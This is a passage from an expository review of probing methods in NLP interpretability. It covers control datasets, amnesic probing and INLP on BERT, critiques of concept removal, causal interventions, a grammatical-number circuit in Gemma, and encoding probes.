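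They then froze the encoders and ran the tense and number tasks of Conneau and colleagues. These are the accuracies for a BiLSTM-max encoder, where guessing gives 50%:

| Property | Pretrained word vectors: random sample | Pretrained: property constant | Word vectors from scratch: random sample | From scratch: property constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 81.1 | 81.0 | 61.1 | 61.5 |
| Subject number | 78.6 | 79.5 | 70.3 | 70.6 |
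| Object number | 74.8 | 72.4 | 64.7 | 64.3 |

With pretrained word vectors, holding the property constant never lowered probing accuracy by more than 2.6 points in the twelve comparisons across three properties and four encoder designs. A probing accuracy of 81% for tense is therefore no evidence that an encoder needed tense for NLI.

Most of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors. When the vectors were initialised randomly and trained only on NLI, accuracy on tense fell by about 20 points. The remaining accuracy above 50% may come partly from the probe memorising labels, which it can do even with random word vectors.

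The subsets are not perfect controls. Only the main verb's tense is constant, so other verbs can still vary in tense. The labels also came from parser-based rules, which matched the original probing labels for tense only 89% of the time. An encoder might therefore have gained a little from tracking tense.

### A letter that carries no information

To remove these doubts, Ravichander and colleagues invented a miniature version of NLI. The sentences are strings of the letters *a*, *b* and *c*, and a premise entails a hypothesis if both begin with the same letter. So *b* entails *bc*, but not *acb*. The probe has to detect whether a string contains a *c*. The letter never comes first, and its relation to the label differs between four datasets:

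- **Noise.** Half of the strings, chosen at random, contain a *c*.
- **Uncorrelated.** Premises that begin with *a* contain a *c*, which on its own says nothing about the label.
- **Partial.** All strings that begin with *a* contain a *c*, so an encoder can look for *c* instead of an initial *a*.
- **Full.** Both strings contain a *c* whenever the premise entails the hypothesis, so *c* alone gives away the label.

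Probes detected the *c* well above chance in all four cases, including the noise dataset, where recording the *c* doesn't help an encoder with the training task. A probe can therefore find information that the task didn't require. In the full dataset, an encoder can succeed by comparing first letters or by looking for *c*, and a successful probe doesn't show which rule the encoder learned.

An oversized probe doesn't explain the result, because probes with as few as 10 hidden units also did well, and larger ones were not consistently better. Smaller encoders solved the main task about as well as larger ones but recorded the *c* less accurately, so irrelevant information may be kept mainly when the encoder has spare capacity.

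Ravichander and colleagues still think probing is useful when someone plans to use the embeddings in another system, because what the embeddings contain then matters, regardless of how it got there.

### Removing a property from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested for use directly. They erased a property from BERT's embeddings and measured how much worse BERT became at predicting words. For part of speech, the procedure is:

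1. Train a linear classifier to predict part of speech from BERT's last-layer vectors.
2. Remove the directions that the classifier relies on from every vector. For a single direction *w* of length 1, the new vector is *h*′ = *h* − (*w* · *h*)*w*. Then *w* · *h*′ = 0, so the classifier has nothing left to go on.
3. Train a new classifier on the new vectors, since other directions may also reveal part of speech, and remove its directions too. Repeat until a new classifier does no more than one point better than always guessing the most common label.
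4. Pass the cleaned vectors to BERT's word-prediction layer and count the correct predictions.

Steps 1 to 3 are called iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. Removing any directions loses some information, so Elazar and colleagues also removed an equal number of random directions. If this reduces BERT's performance as much as removing the property does, there is no evidence that BERT used the property.

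In their first experiment BERT could see the word it had to predict, and with unaltered vectors it was right 94% of the time. The last two columns show its accuracy after each kind of removal:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Random directions | Property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
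| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

A probe can predict fairly accurately whether a word starts or ends a phrase, yet erasing this information slightly improved BERT's predictions. Erasing the 12 parts of speech lowered BERT's accuracy by 32 points, while the random control lowered it by less than 5. Across the six properties, probe accuracy and importance to BERT's predictions were practically uncorrelated. With only six properties, even a correlation of 0.8 would not have been significant, so the contrast between phrase boundaries and parts of speech is better evidence that a probe can find information the model doesn't use.

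Elazar and colleagues conclude that dependency labels, parts of speech and named entities all matter for word prediction. The evidence for dependency labels is weak, because removing 738 of 768 dimensions leaves almost no information, whichever directions are removed. When the researchers hid the word from BERT, as in its pretraining, it predicted the word correctly 4.7% of the time, whether they had removed the directions that encode dependency labels or random ones.

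When a word was hidden, erasing information about the 12 parts of speech lowered BERT's accuracy at predicting the word from 57.0% to 33.3%. Accuracy fell from 78% to 4% on conjunctions and from 82% to 17% on determiners, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In some sentences, BERT predicted *rotate* instead of *and*, or *final* instead of *a*, after the erasure. BERT seems to use part of speech mostly to decide that a small grammatical word belongs in the gap.

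The effect of erasing a property also depends on the layer. When the word was hidden, erasing part of speech hurt BERT's predictions most around layer 3 and in layer 12, although probes could read it accurately only towards the last layers. The layer with the best probing score is therefore a poor guide to where a model uses a property. Erasing phrase boundaries did some harm in the middle layers, so they may have been irrelevant at the last layer only because BERT had already used them.

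### When erasing goes wrong

INLP removes only what a linear classifier can read, so it can leave information behind. When Elazar and colleagues erased part of speech from one of the first seven layers while the model could still see the word, probes on later layers came within 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy. If erasing a property in an early layer has no effect on the output, the model may have recovered the property in a later layer.

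INLP can also remove too much. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct label back as 32 extra numbers and retrained the output layer. After the removal of the 12 parts of speech, this raised accuracy from 61.9% to 97.3%, so the label could make up for the damage. For dependency labels, accuracy reached only 73.8%, so the removal must have destroyed other information.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, object that the drop in accuracy itself can mislead. An invented example shows the problem. Suppose that an embedding has two numbers. The model's prediction depends only on whether the first is positive, and the second records whether the subject is plural (positive) or singular (negative). To erase number cleanly, one would remove the direction (0, 1). But if the two numbers tend to go together in the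 training data, the probe may learn a slanted direction such as (0.6, 0.8). Removing that has these effects:

- (1, 2), a plural, becomes (−0.32, 0.24)
- (1, −2), a singular, becomes (1.6, −1.2)

The model now gives the wrong answer for the plural. A researcher who saw accuracy fall would mistakenly conclude that the model had used grammatical number.

Kumar and colleagues proved that a probe can rely partly on unrelated features even when the property's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. This happens whenever the unrelated features also separate the classes among the examples closest to the boundary. In experiments on four datasets, INLP removed more of the information the main task needed as the correlation between the property and the main task grew, until the main classifier did no better than chance. Removing random directions as a control can't detect this fault, because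 it controls for how much information the researcher removes but not for which information.

More precise removal methods do less damage. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared INLP with two alternatives. Mean projection removes the directions that separate the average vectors of the classes, and LEACE blocks linear prediction while changing the vectors as little as possible. In two of three cases, removing random directions hurt the main task more than INLP did, so INLP gave no evidence that the model used the information. This did not happen with the other two methods. In all three cases, returning the correct label also restored more of the accuracy with these methods than with INLP.

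### Changing a property instead of erasing it

Another option is to replace the property's value, for example by making a singular subject look plural. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) compared both approaches on BERT. The model had to fill the gap in sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where *locks* is right because *boy* is singular. The interventions targeted the subject's grammatical number and were supposed to leave the number of the other noun, *keys*, unchanged.

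To check this, Canby and colleagues trained separate probes on other sentences, chosen so that the two nouns' numbers were unrelated. Completeness is how closely the probe's reading of the subject matches the goal, which is the opposite number after a change and a 50–50 guess after an erasure. The second score, preservation, is how little the reading of the other noun changes. (They call it selectivity, but it has nothing to do with control tasks.) Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, 2*CP*/(*C* + *P*), which is low if either is low. These are the results for BERT's last layer:

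| Method | Effect on the property | Completeness | Preservation | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | changes it, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Three gradient-based methods | change it, non-linear | 0.73–0.89 | 0.37–0.40 | 0.51–0.55 |
| INLP | erases it, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | erases it, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP but moves each vector to the other side of their boundaries, so the difference in scores comes from how the two methods use the classifiers. Canby and colleagues suggest a reason for this difference. A sentence about *boys* shows what a change from singular to plural should produce, but no English sentence has a subject without number, so the probes used to check an erasure were never trained on such an embedding. Their confident predictions after an erasure may therefore reflect this gap in training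 as much as any remaining information, which makes the low scores for INLP and RLACE hard to interpret.

No method was reliable in every layer. The gradient-based methods did best in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep did best in layers 10 to 12. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) has since applied the same three scores to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the much smaller Pythia-70M.

BERT normally picks the right verb form in 98.6% of these sentences. At most settings, AlterRep made it choose the wrong form almost every time. This may be weaker evidence that BERT uses the subject's number than it seems, because the last-layer vector at the gap feeds straight into the word prediction. At that point, "plural subject" and "plural verb comes next" are practically the same information, so changing it may amount to changing the prediction directly. A more informative test would intervene earlier and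 trace how the information reaches the output.

### A number signal in Gemma

In *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) traced how Google's Gemma 2B, a left-to-right model, uses the number of a subject to predict its verb. They used pairs of sentences that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural (*executive* or *executives*), so the next word should be *has* in one and *have* in the other. They ran the model on one sentence, replaced a single internal vector with the corresponding vector from the other sentence, and checked whether the prediction moved towards the other sentence's verb. By repeating this for each part of the network, they found where the information about number travels.

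Information about whether the subject is singular or plural reaches the verb's position mainly through one attention head in layer 13. (An attention head moves information between word positions.) The head's output varies mostly along a single direction, with singular subjects at one end and plural ones at the other. One neuron in the same layer then responds to this signal. A positive value of the neuron makes *are* and *were* more likely, and a negative value makes *is*, *has* and *was* more likely.

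The same head was also the most important one for Spanish sentences. Ferrando and Costa-jussà therefore took the direction they had found in English, **d**, and added it to the head's output **a** while Gemma processed Spanish:

**a**′ = **a** ± α**d**

The coefficient α sets how strongly **d** is added or subtracted, and the researchers chose it on separate sentences. Adding **d** made the model prefer plural verbs after singular subjects, and subtracting it did the reverse. The model's other likely predictions stayed mostly the same, so the change did not simply disrupt the model.

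A probe trained on this head's English output would have found grammatical number, and here the model does use it. The Spanish result is especially convincing because a direction that only reflected some pattern in the English sentences would probably not have controlled Spanish verbs. Pushing along a direction shows that it can control the verb, but a head in layer 17 also contributes, so the model's normal prediction doesn't depend on this signal alone. In the newer Gemma 2 2B, the English direction weakened the preference for the right Spanish verb for both singular and plural subjects, but reversed it only for plural subjects.

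Ferrando and Costa-jussà studied only Gemma models and two fairly similar languages. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) extends the comparison to more languages, including some, like Swedish, where present-tense verbs have the same form for every subject.

### Reconstructing embeddings from linguistic features

A property can also be decodable but make up only a tiny part of an embedding. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, measure this with an encoding probe, which reverses the usual direction. Instead of predicting a property from the embedding, a linear regression predicts the embedding from a list of properties. Its score is the unexplained variance:

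UV = squared reconstruction error / total variance of the embeddings

The researchers then leave out one group of properties and fit the regression again. The rise in UV measures what that group contributes beyond the others. Ordinary probing scores can't be compared this way, because 90% on one task and 70% on another aren't on a common scale.

The BERT analysis used two groups of features. The lexical group is each word's context-free fastText vector. The syntactic group contains the word's part of speech, dependency label, depth in the parse tree and position, along with the depth of the whole tree and the number of words. Leaving out either group raised UV, though leaving out the lexical group raised it more. The syntactic group therefore explains something that the fastText vector doesn't.

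That is evidence against the idea that probes find syntax only because they recognise words, but it isn't conclusive. Word position and sentence length are surface properties, and BERT's input already encodes position. The lexical group also leaves out the neighbouring words, so the syntactic labels may partly stand in for them, as Kunz and Kuhlmann's context-only hypothesis suggests.

The size of each group also affects comparisons between groups. When Shen and colleagues cut the fastText vectors from 100 numbers to 25, the lexical contribution in a speech model fell to about 57% of its original value. They consider it safer to compare the same group across models.

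The two kinds of probe differed most clearly on a speech model trained to identify speakers. Ordinary probes could still recognise speech sounds from its top layers with some success, but those sounds contributed almost nothing to the reconstruction, and the speaker's identity accounted for nearly all of it.

The encoding probe shows how much of an embedding a property explains, but not whether the model uses that property. A model may not use a property that explains a lot of variance, and it may depend on one that explains very little. In Gemma, for example, grammatical number is encoded in a single direction, yet that direction can determine the verb's form. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method is observational and can't establish what the model does with the information.

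### How often researchers test for use

Interventions are still uncommon in research on syntax. In the review by Graichen and colleagues, only 19% of the work on transformers used them, and the rest was purely observational. Of the review's 337 articles, 140 are about internal mechanisms, but only about 64 (19% of 337) used interventions, so more than half of the 140 did not.

The number of probing studies on bidirectional models such as BERT fell from 27 in 2022 to 11 in 2023, after Belinkov's critical review appeared in a journal. Graichen and colleagues suggest that researchers had become more aware of the method's limits, though interest was also moving to left-to-right models. They recommend using more interventions and combining them with observational methods, because no single method is sufficient.
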